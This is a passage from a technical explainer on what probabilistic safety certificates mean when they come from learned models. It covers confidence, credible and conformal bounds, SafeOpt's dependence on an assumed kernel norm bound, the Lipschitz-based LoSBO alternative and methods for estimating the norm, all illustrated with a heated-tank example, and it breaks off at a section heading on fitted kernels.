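# What high-probability safety guarantees promise when the probabilities come from learned models

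## What a high-probability safety guarantee says

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a statement such as "this controller stays within its limits with probability 99%". Engineers compute these guarantees for robots, vehicles, medical devices and industrial plants whose behaviour they cannot predict exactly. Often nobody can fully describe the physics or the disturbances, so engineers fit a model to data and calculate the probability from it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists robot learning, controller tuning and automated deep brain stimulation as uses of one family of such methods. The computed statement is a certificate, which specifies an unsafe event and puts an upper limit on its probability, provided that certain assumptions hold.

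Suppose the controller heats a tank of chemicals. The unsafe event might be the liquid going above 75 °C. The promise also needs a time horizon, since one control step, one batch and a year of operation are very different promises in the same words. Then there is the failure level, written δ, which is the probability with which the statement may turn out false even though every assumption holds. Here 99% means δ = 0.01. Something also has to be random, or the word "probability" has no meaning. It could be the sensor noise, the disturbances, the choice of data or the engineer's own uncertainty about the tank. Finally there are the assumptions about all of this, which go by the letter A. Put together, a certificate has the form

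P(violation | A) ≤ δ

where the bar means "given". The calculation takes place inside a world where A is true. Neither side of the inequality measures whether A is true of the actual tank, and that probability has to come from somewhere else.

### Three readings of the same 99%

At one fixed heater setting, the liquid always reaches the same peak temperature θ, but nobody knows its value. A sensor measures θ four times. Each reading has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so the average of the four has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The engineer wants an upper bound on θ that holds "with probability 99%".

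In the frequentist interpretation, the tank is fixed and the noise varies. The engineer takes the average reading and adds 2.33 °C, because only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its centre. If the engineer repeated the four readings many times, θ would stay the same, the bound would vary, and 99% of the bounds would be above θ. This is a confidence bound (with two ends, a confidence interval), and its guarantee has to hold for every possible value of θ. Certificates that use a Gaussian process, a model that gives a best guess and an error bar for an unknown function at every input, often take this form. Fiedler and colleagues state that the probability is over the process that generates the data, while the unknown function stays fixed.

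The Bayesian reading treats the data as fixed and θ as varying, but only in the sense that the engineer does not know it. The engineer starts from a prior, the probabilities given to the possible values of θ before seeing data. Suppose experience with similar tanks suggests a peak near 70 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the four readings then average 72 °C. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the updated probabilities, which is centred on 71 °C with a standard deviation of 0.71 °C. Its 99% upper bound is 72.6 °C, and the confidence bound is 74.3 °C, so using the prior lowers the bound by 1.7 °C. The remaining uncertainty about θ is epistemic, meaning that more data could reduce it. A hundred more readings, for example, would shrink the posterior's standard deviation.

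Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, give a certificate of this sort. From observations of an unknown system, they compute a set of starting states from which some control keeps the system safe. The set lies inside the true safe set with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, if the system's dynamics are a draw from the prior. They checked the 90% version on 100 batches of 10,000 functions drawn from the posterior, and the required bound held for 90.0% of the functions on average. Since the test functions came from the same posterior as the bound, this confirms the calculation but doesn't test the prior. They also tried a system that the model could not represent exactly, and the bound held with all three priors they fitted. That is encouraging, but a single system can't show how often the bound would hold across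 systems.

Conformal prediction gives a third meaning. Batches may now peak at different temperatures, and a model predicts each batch's peak. The engineer takes 99 past batches that were not used to fit the model and finds the largest amount by which any of them overshot its prediction. The next batch will overshoot by more than that with probability at most 1%, provided the hundred batches are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The probability is taken over the whole collection of batches, old and new, and the guarantee concerns the next observed peak, not any hidden θ. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that this works for small samples and for any predictive model, even an extremely poor one, though a poor model gives a wide margin.

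Coverage is how often an interval or set contains the true value. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases and over the draw of the calibration data. Conditional coverage, which is coverage for a particular kind of case, may be far worse. If one batch in fifty uses an impure ingredient, the margin could fail on half of those batches and still meet its overall 1% failure limit, as long as it held for all the others.

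### Why a 99% credible interval can miss more often than 1%

A Bayesian interval is called a credible interval because its guarantee differs from that of a confidence interval. Suppose the tank is unusual and its true peak is 74 °C. The prior pulls every estimate halfway back towards 70 °C, so over repeated sets of four readings, the "99%" credible bound is above the true peak only 24% of the time. The figure is 61% for a tank that peaks at 73 °C and above 99.9% for an ordinary tank that peaks at 70 °C. Averaged over all possible tanks, weighted by their prior probability, it is exactly 99%.

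So the credible bound holds with its stated probability on average over the population of tanks that the prior describes, but it can fail far more often for a particular tank, and a safety engineer usually has only one. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, between prior-averaged coverage and coverage at each fixed value of the parameter.

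This matters less when there is more data per unknown. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), a paper on combining a few human labels with many machine-made ones, reports a test on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with its own true parameter. About 5% of the 95% intervals missed, as they should. The researchers then took 20 of the missed parameters and simulated 1,000 new datasets for each. The intervals missed 4.49% of the time overall, and no more than 54 times in 1,000 for any single parameter. The overall rate would probably have been much higher if the original misses had come from parameters for which the intervals are unreliable. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains this behaviour. With a correct model, a fixed number of parameters and enough data, the prior's influence fades, and credible and confidence intervals coincide. With 400 readings instead of four, the credible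 bound for the 74 °C tank covers 97% of the time.

But many safety methods estimate a whole function, which amounts to infinitely many unknowns, and the theorem gives no general guarantee in that case. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) reviews results for a signal observed in noise. Coverage is typically good when functions drawn from the prior are typically rougher than the true one. When they are smoother, coverage can be zero, with intervals that are far too small. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) points to the same failure even with Gaussian noise and a matching Gaussian prior, which is about the most convenient setting statisticians have.

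Estimating the smoothness from the data only partly solves the problem. Szabó and colleagues prove that the intervals still miss some functions. Their example looks smooth at the resolution the data can reach but is rougher at finer scales, so the procedure chooses too smooth a prior and makes the interval too narrow. They add that such functions are unlikely under any of the priors. This is reassuring only if you believe that the functions that occur in practice, such as the behavior of a faulty valve, are distributed according to the prior.

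### A guarantee about a guarantee

In the example with 99 calibration batches, the conformal margin fails on 1% of new batches, averaged over all the sets of 99 batches the engineer might have collected. But the margin from the one set the engineer did collect has its own fixed failure rate, which may be above or below 1%.

*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (Calafiore, 2026) studies controllers that plan ahead while keeping a margin for prediction errors. It gives a formula for the chance that the margin's true failure rate exceeds a level α. If the margin is the largest of N past errors, that chance is (1 − α)^N, which is 37% for N = 99 and α = 1%. More than a third of engineers who correctly set a margin this way from 99 errors would therefore get one that fails more than 1% of the time, and about one in twenty would get one that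 fails more than 3% of the time.

Many certificates therefore combine two probabilities: with confidence 1 − δ over the data, the failure rate is at most α. Here α bounds the failure rate in future operation with the data fixed, and 1 − δ is the chance of drawing data for which that bound holds. To have 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, the engineer needs 459 batches. Calafiore's result also requires independent draws from one distribution, whereas the averaged promise requires only exchangeability. The engineer cannot check afterwards whether the bound holds for the data drawn.

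*Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) separates the two sources of chance in the same way. The inner probability is over a randomly chosen plant, and the outer one is over the random sample used to set the threshold. A reader can combine the two into a single number. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) has an example in which, with confidence 0.96, the system is safe with probability at least 0.93. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 4% of draws, where the failure rate could be as high as 1, so the overall chance of failure is at most 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.07, or about 11%.

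A guarantee that holds "with 99% confidence, for every state" is stronger than one that holds "for each state, with 99% confidence", because it covers all states at once. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) prove both kinds for a single step, but extend only the stronger kind directly to many steps. The states a system passes through are not chosen in advance, so a guarantee that holds separately for each fixed state does not automatically hold along the system's path.

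### One step and a whole run

A controller can have a low probability of failing at each step and still be likely to fail during a long run. If it fails with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so its chance of failing at least once is about 63%.

Independence is an assumption. If the same bad days cause every failure, the risk for the run could be as low as 1%. If no run ever has more than one failure, it could reach 100%. Adding up the risks of the steps gives a safe upper limit without knowing how the failures are related, a rule known as the union bound or Boole's inequality. Calafiore uses it to bound the risk over T updates of the controller by T times the risk of one. The updates don't have to be independent, but the risk bound must hold at each one, given everything that has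 happened so far. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to driving, over consecutive blocks of steps, and gets a total risk that grows at most in proportion to time. At 1% a step, the bound reaches 100% after 100 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish "stagewise" constraints, which concern only the next state, from "joint" or "mission-wide" constraints, which cover the entire path. A designer who wants 99% safety over 100 steps can use Boole's inequality to turn the joint constraint into stagewise ones, allowing a 0.01% chance of violation at each step. This is often stricter than necessary, and it requires a lot of data. Wu and colleagues prove that safety holds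 over k steps with probability at least (1 − α)^k, where α is the allowed chance of violation per step. With ten adjustable parameters and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 2,900 disturbance samples for α = 1%, and about 290,000 for 99% safety over 100 steps.

A guarantee with no end date is even harder to meet. The chance of ever breaking the limit is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the first break happens at that step. Cordiano and colleagues point out that these chances must shrink fast enough to keep the sum below the allowed risk. This is possible in a system that settles down as its disturbances fade, but not in one where each step carries the same independent 1% chance of breaking the limit.

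### What each promise leans on

All of these calculations require some information about the disturbances or the data. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives a guarantee over a fixed horizon from a condition on single steps, but notes that checking the condition means computing a probability over a distribution that is often unknown. Learned models are used to supply the missing information, and they can be wrong in more than one way.

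A model is misspecified when it cannot represent the process that generates the data, or when its fixed settings rule that process out. For example, a model that allows only straight-line relations between heater power and temperature is misspecified if the liquid starts to boil. As Haußmann and colleagues note, fixing this requires a richer model or better assumptions, not more data.

Distribution shift occurs when the cases met in use come from a different distribution than the data behind the certificate, for example when the engineer collects batches in winter and runs the tank in summer. Some methods report more uncertainty when this happens and others do not. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) state in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* that their guarantee applies only where the test and training distributions are identical.

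A model is calibrated over a specified set of cases if its stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Of all the batches it gives a 2% chance of overheating, about 2% should overheat. Calibration is a useful check, but a model can pass it without being able to distinguish dangerous batches from safe ones. For example, a model that gives every batch the plant's average rate is calibrated over those batches. A misspecified model can also have correct coverage on the cases tested, so passing a coverage test doesn't mean that the model is right.

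The table lists the main methods and the assumption each one depends on. A Gaussian process's kernel specifies how strongly an unknown function's values at two inputs are related, and therefore how smooth the function is assumed to be. The norm bound B is an assumed upper limit on that function's complexity, as measured by the kernel.

| Method | What the probability is over | Assumption that carries the promise |
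|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process bound, frequentist | Measurement noise, with the function fixed | The function's complexity is below the norm bound B |
| Gaussian process bound, Bayesian | Functions from the prior, given the data | The true function is a draw from the prior with the chosen kernel |
| Bayesian neural network | Network weights, given the data | The prior and noise model suit the system, and the approximate posterior is close to the exact one |
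| Bayesian harm bound | Hypotheses about the world, given the data | The true hypothesis is among those considered, with enough prior weight |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration cases and the new case | Old and new cases are exchangeable |

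## Gaussian process safety bounds and the smoothness constant they assume

A large family of safe-learning methods depends on the norm bound B, a single number chosen before any data arrive. Suppose the engineer wants to find a better heater setting for the tank by trying different ones, without letting the liquid pass 75 °C in any trial. Let f(x) be the safety margin at setting x, defined as the limit minus the peak temperature, in units of 10 °C. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least 0. The engineer doesn't know f but can run a batch at any setting and measure the margin with some error.

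### The posterior mean and variance

Gaussian process regression puts a prior on whole functions. Under this prior, the values of f at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero, and the kernel k(x, x′) supplies the covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel. With distances measured in units of its length scale, it is

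k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2)

The values of f at two settings a tenth of a length scale apart have a correlation of 0.995, so they should be almost equal. At four length scales apart, the correlation is 0.0003, so a reading at one setting gives almost no information about the other.

Suppose the engineer has readings y at t settings. Let K be the t × t matrix of kernel values between those settings, kₓ the list of kernel values between them and a new setting x, λ the noise variance that the model assumes, and I the identity matrix. The posterior mean and variance at x are then

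μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₓ

Suppose the engineer has a single reading, a margin of 1 at setting 0, which means a peak of 65 °C. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 1 °C, so λ = 0.01. At setting 1, one length scale away, the kernel value is 0.607. The predicted margin there has a mean of 0.607/1.01 = 0.60 and a variance of 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.64, so the error bar σ is 0.80.

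The formula for the mean includes the readings y, but the formula for the variance does not. With a fixed kernel, the width of the interval therefore depends only on where the engineer took data. If the reading at setting 0 had been −3, the mean at setting 1 would be −1.8 and σ would still be 0.80. The engineer might also measure 1 at setting 0 and then −1 at setting 0.1. Under this model the difference between the two readings should have a standard deviation of 0.17, so a difference of 2 is more than eleven standard deviations. Most engineers would start to doubt the model, but the error bars are the same as if both readings had been 1.

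### How SafeOpt decides what to try

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, uses these error bars to search for the best setting while avoiding unsafe ones. It needs at least one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe, and a number L that limits how steeply f can change. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all readings so far. Compute a lower bound μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x) for every setting, keeping the tightest bounds found in any round.
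2. Extend the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set has a lower bound of at least h + L·|x − x′|, where h is the safety threshold (0 for the tank). Even the steepest allowed fall between x and x′ would then leave x′ safe.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still be the best one and those where a good reading could admit new settings.
4. Run the next batch at whichever of these has the widest interval.

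*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the method to quadrotors, starting from controller parameters known to be safe. A variant popular in robotics omits the smoothness constant L and treats a setting as safe once its own lower confidence bound exceeds the safety threshold.

Either way, safety depends on the lower bound being correct. If f dips below it somewhere in the safe set, the method may run an unsafe batch, and nothing in its own calculations will look wrong. SafeOpt therefore needs a multiplier β for which

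|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every setting x and every round

with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise.

### Where B enters

It is tempting to set β = 2, since about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. But that 95% applies to one setting at one moment, and it averages over functions drawn from the prior. SafeOpt needs a bound that holds at all settings and in all rounds, for one fixed function. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a multiplier that follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2013:

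β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

R sets the scale of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The determinant grows as readings accumulate, and it grows faster when they are spread out. This term helps loosen the bound enough to hold in every round, even though the engineer chooses each setting after seeing the earlier readings. The δ term, as usual, loosens the bound further when higher confidence is required.

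B is the assumed upper limit on the norm of f. The functions in a kernel's space are weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. With the squared-exponential kernel, a function of norm B never exceeds B in size and never changes by more than B per length scale, so a function that falls from 1 at setting 0 to −1 at setting 0.1 needs a norm of at least 20. The function that does this with the smallest norm is the sum of two bumps of opposite sign, each about 200 high, that almost cancel. The formula also assumes that f belongs to the kernel's space and that the engineer fixed the kernel in advance instead of fitting it to the data.

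Equation (7) in the preprint by Fiedler and colleagues mistakenly has 2 ln det where the formula above has ln det. The next line of the preprint, which is meant to be equal to it, has ln det without the factor of 2. That version is right, because the determinant in the underlying theorem has an exponent of one half. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) also omits the factor of 2. The misprint is harmless for safety because it makes β larger. In the tank example, it would increase the part of β that comes after B from 3.72 to 4.29.

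The next table applies the formula to the single reading at setting 0, with R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. It follows the robotics variant, in which a setting counts as safe when its own lower bound is at least 0.

| Choice | β | Lower bound at setting 1 | Settings that count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2 | −1.0 | within 0.46 of setting 0 |
| B = 2.5 | 6.2 | −4.4 | within 0.12 of setting 0 |
| B = 10 | 13.7 | −10.3 | none |

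The data, the kernel and the noise are the same in every row. With β = 2, the engineer may move almost half a length scale from the first setting. With B = 10, even setting 0, where a batch stayed 10 °C below the limit, has a lower bound of −0.37, so it doesn't count as safe. At setting 1, the bound for B = 10 allows a peak of 178 °C.

That last figure is a looser bound than B gives alone. A function of norm at most 10 cannot go below −10 anywhere, with or without data, but the formula gives −10.3 after one reading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the limit that the norm imposes to define the set of possible systems before any data are collected.

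Some of this looseness is avoidable. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) split the error into a part due to unexplored settings, which is proportional to B, and a part due to noise, which does not depend on B. In simulations with up to 1,000 readings, their intervals were narrower than those from Abbasi-Yadkori's bound in every scenario they tried. The gain comes from the noise part, so for the tank with B = 10, the part due to unexplored settings would still be about 8 units, or 80 °C, at setting 1.

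### What happened when the multiplier was wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested the multipliers on functions they had built themselves, so they knew the norms. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 from a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy readings, computed the interval with β = 2, and checked whether the function stayed inside it everywhere. On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so the failures must have been concentrated on some functions, with others almost unaffected.

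A function can leave the interval without causing an unsafe experiment, so they also ran SafeOpt. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and L to 1.1 times the steepest slope of the true function. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with 20 rounds per run and δ = 0.01 wherever they used the formula. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried an unsafe input. No run did so with the formula and the true norm of 10. With the formula and a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs (13.4%) did, well above the 1% limit set by δ.

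| Method | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

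Performance here is the height of the chosen input above the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible. (LoSBO is the authors' own alternative, described below.)

The certificate is supposed to limit the failure rate to at most 1% for each fixed function. With B = 2.5, the rate was 13% for at least one of the 100 functions, but the average was 0.859%, so an engineer who tested the method on many systems and averaged the results would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held. The invalid bound also gave better final performance than the valid one, by about six percentage points, so anyone who chose B by performance would choose the unsafe value.

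The valid bound is very conservative. None of its runs on the 100 functions was unsafe, although the certificate would have permitted 100 unsafe runs per function. The drawback is that 30% of its runs never started.

These were artificial functions, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a real robot would have trouble. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that fixed multipliers have worked in practice. They list published implementations with β = 2, 3 and 4, and to their knowledge every implementation of SafeOpt before theirs used a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be reasonable if a few crashes are acceptable and the engineer can adjust β after them, but SafeOpt is for cases where no crash is acceptable, so β has to be right from the first trial.

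### Why engineers cannot supply B

An engineer may well know that the tank's peak temperature rises by at most 20 °C for each step of the heater dial, but no known method turns such knowledge into a bound on the norm. For many kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, and there are several exact expressions for it. Fiedler and colleagues examined these expressions and found that, except in trivial cases, none gives a concrete upper limit on the norm from realistic prior knowledge.

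The norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists norms for the sine wave sin(2πx) under three Matérn kernels of different smoothness. The norm is 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. A function with a single sharp corner has a norm of 1.5 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two. Even an engineer who knew the function perfectly would need to recalculate B after every change of kernel.

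The function's behaviour in the unsafe region can also account for most of its norm. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a at every step. At a = 0.9999 the state shrinks towards zero, and at a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. If performance is measured by distance from zero, this tiny change in a causes an enormous change in performance. A valid B has to cover this jump, even though SafeOpt is supposed to stay away from it.

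Even specialists can set B too low. In a control test, Teutsch and colleagues used B = 1 for the hidden function exp(−x²)·sin(10x). This function reaches about 0.98 and −0.98 at two points that their kernel treats as practically unrelated, so its norm is at least √2 × 0.98, or 1.38. This doesn't affect their theorem, but the test violated the theorem's assumption. They compared how often each bound left the controller a permitted action and the control cost of those actions, and neither measure would show that B was too small.

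Setting B very high can prevent a run from starting. In the experiments above, doubling B from its true value to 20 raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. An engineer with no feel for the norm won't know which values are very high. In some methods, a larger B also requires more computation. Vignola and colleagues draw random versions of the system's dynamics from a Gaussian process and require the controller to be safe in all of them. For a system with one state variable, the number of draws needed for their guarantee grows like exp(B²/2). With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, it is at least 2 × 10²². They report that far fewer draws gave safe controllers in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those controllers.

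Most newer work keeps the assumption. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) requires norm bounds on both the function and the noise, though it needs no probability distribution for the noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes the exact norm is known. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes the confidence bounds behind SafeOpt as often conservative and dependent on a norm bound and a correct kernel.

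### Replacing B with a limit on the slope

Apart from conformal versions of SafeOpt, researchers have tried either to do without B or to estimate it. Fiedler and colleagues do without it in Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. SafeOpt already uses a slope limit L, known as a Lipschitz constant. LoSBO adds a limit E on the size of the measurement error and uses only these two numbers to decide what is safe. After a reading y at setting x₀, it admits every setting x for which

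y − E − L·|x − x₀| ≥ h

The proof takes one line:

f(x) ≥ f(x₀) − L·|x − x₀| ≥ y − E − L·|x − x₀| ≥ h

The first inequality is the slope limit. The second holds because the true value at x₀ is at most E below the reading, and the third is the admission rule. Since the initial settings are safe and each new one passes the rule, every setting that LoSBO tries is safe. The guarantee contains no probability and does not depend on the kernel. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next. A bad model can therefore waste experiments but cannot cause an unsafe one, and the engineer can adjust β freely.

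In the tank example, a norm of 10 implies a slope of at most 10. With L = 10 and E = 0.1, LoSBO admits all settings within 0.09 of setting 0, whereas SafeOpt with B = 10 admitted none. If the engineer knows that the peak changes by at most 20 °C per length scale, then L = 2 and the range widens to 0.45. This range comes with a proof, unlike the almost identical range that β = 2 gave.

LoSBO also had the best results in the experiments, with no unsafe runs and a final performance of 90.9%. But the experiments were designed to satisfy its assumptions. The noise was uniform between fixed limits, and L came from the true function, which engineers don't have in practice. SafeOpt received the same L, so the comparison between the two was fair. The experiments show that LoSBO works well when L is correct, but they don't test whether engineers can find a correct L.

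Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that L could come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and they leave it to practitioners to judge each case. This is an improvement on B, because an engineer can at least argue about degrees per dial step. Choosing L can still be hard, and estimating it from experiments does not solve the problem, since those experiments would themselves have to be safe. The system that turns unstable at a = 1 is a problem for L too, because performance is extremely steep near that point. A valid L would be huge, so LoSBO could take only tiny steps, even where the function is nearly flat.

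The noise limit E needs similar care, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If the engineer sets E at three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E is about 2.7%. Not every such reading leads to an unsafe trial, but the guarantee no longer holds with certainty. Even when E is correct, a safe setting close to the threshold can produce a reading below it and set off a false alarm. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E in their experiments to avoid this. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore enough to find the best safe setting. Its designers suspect that it fails to in some unusual cases, though they have not seen one.

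### Estimating the norm from data

Data can show that B is too small. It is easy to compute the smallest norm of any function that passes through a given set of exact readings. The true function passes through them too, so its norm must be at least that large. Exact readings of 1 at setting 0 and −1 at setting 0.1, for example, would rule out B = 10, because they require a norm of at least 20. But no finite set of readings can show that B is large enough, since the function might have a narrow spike between two of them. Any upper estimate of the norm needs a further assumption about how the function behaves at unmeasured settings.

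In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate random functions that agree with the readings so far and compute their norms. The estimate of B is at least the average of these norms plus a margin for having generated only finitely many functions. A neural network trained on artificial examples supplies a starting value. Their theorem states that this estimate exceeds the true norm with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the expected norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. The guarantee depends almost entirely on this condition. Generating more functions shrinks the margin and brings the average closer to its expected value, but it doesn't show that the expected value is at least the true norm for the tank. The engineer needs to know this, and the theorem assumes it.

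The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues instead assumes that the true norm is another independent draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The method generates 1,000 functions, sets aside roughly the 80 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as B. If the assumption holds, then with 99% confidence over the random functions, this B exceeds the true norm with probability at least 90%. The confidence interval has its own failure level of 1%, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much lower than the 99% for SafeOpt with a known B. Users can choose a higher probability, but it requires a larger B.

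In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm only twice. However, the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions used to produce the estimate, and their norms were between 1 and 10. With the paper's settings of about 500 bumps and weights between −1 and 1, a random function has a norm of around 13 before any data constrain it. The estimates therefore started from functions whose norms were typically larger than that of any test function. Smaller weights would have produced smaller norms, so the engineer now has to guess how large the weights should be instead of guessing B.

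Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption puts a prior on f and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. For a single tank, the guarantee therefore has the same weakness as the credible bounds in the previous section.

The method has still done well in experiments. On an artificial function of norm 5, it stayed safe and found the best input. SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs with B = 1 and failed to find the best one with B = 25, but it was not tested with a B close to 5. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. Part of its success comes from estimating a separate norm for the neighbourhood of each reading, so that rough behaviour far away does not limit exploration nearby. This makes sense as long as the function is as smooth just outside the explored area as it is inside, which may not be true near the edge of instability.

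Wenzel and colleagues have a better-founded estimate for a narrower problem. They sample the function on finer and finer grids and compute the smallest norm consistent with each set of samples, which rises towards the true norm. For Matérn and similar kernels, the remaining gap should in theory shrink as a power of the grid spacing, so they fit a curve to the values and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. This requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel demands, and the grids to be fine enough for the power law to hold. They describe the extrapolation from finitely many points as partly heuristic. In 16 test cases with a known finite norm, their upper estimate was below the true norm once, by about 0.002%.

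The method needs up to 513 noise-free readings for a function of one variable and up to 6,561 for a function of two. It must be free to sample everywhere, including at unsafe inputs, and it does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. These conditions are realistic when the function is a computer program. The paper's main example is a chemical reactor controller that is too slow to run in real time, so the goal is a fast approximation with a guaranteed error bound. The estimated norm was 46, and for an approximation built from 50 samples, the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 points of a test grid. But the engineer at the tank would have to try a grid of 513 heater settings, including the ones that overheat it.

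## Calibration when the Gaussian process kernel is fitted to the data

The uniform bound behind SafeOpt applies only when the engineer fixes the kernel in advance, and few engineers know enough about their system to do that. Most instead choose a family of kernels, such as the squared-exponential, and use the data to set the length scale, the overall size of the function's variation and often the noise variance. The error bars then depend on the readings through the kernel, so the proof behind the certificate's 99% no longer applies.

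### Choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood

Let one unit of distance now be one step of the heater dial, and let the length scale ℓ be a number that the engineer has to choose. The squared-exponential kernel becomes

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

For each ℓ, the model assigns a probability density to the readings that the engineer actually obtained. This density is the marginal likelihood, and "marginal" means that it averages over all the functions the prior allows. The most common way to choose ℓ, as Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) note in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, is to maximise its logarithm. For t readings y this is

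ln p(y | ℓ) = −½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + λI) − (t/2) ln 2π

where K depends on ℓ, and λ is the noise variance as before. The first term is higher when the readings look typical of the model. The second is higher for models that allow only a narrow range of readings. Together they favour the smoothest model that still explains the data reasonably well.

The choice of ℓ has a large effect on the error bars. With the single reading from the last section, a margin of 1 at setting 0, and λ = 0.01, the error bar σ at setting 1 is 0.80 if ℓ = 1 and 0.34 if ℓ = 3. Under the rule of thumb β = 2, the range of settings that count as safe extends 0.46 steps on either side of setting 0 if ℓ = 1, and three times as far, 1.38 steps, if ℓ = 3. The engineer cannot use the reading to choose between the two lengths, because with only one reading K is 1 whatever ℓ is, so the marginal likelihood is the same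 for both.

Suppose the engineer also measures a margin of 1 at setting 1. If the model's other parameters stay fixed, the marginal likelihood now keeps rising as ℓ grows, so the best fit is a constant function with an infinite length scale. The fitted model's error bar is 0.07, or 0.7 °C, at every setting on the dial, and with β = 2 every setting counts as safe, including those nobody has tried. With ℓ = 1, the error bar at setting 2 would be 0.74. The two readings are only 6.4 times as likely under the infinite length scale as under ℓ = 1, which is weak evidence. Two equal readings on either side of a peak would lead to the same fit.

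This case is extreme, but the problem is common when data are scarce. Capone and colleagues explain that short and long length scales can then fit the readings about equally well, so the true length scale may be much shorter than the one with the highest likelihood. A safe search starts this way, with a few readings close to a setting the engineer already trusts.

### Why the bound treats the fitted kernel as known

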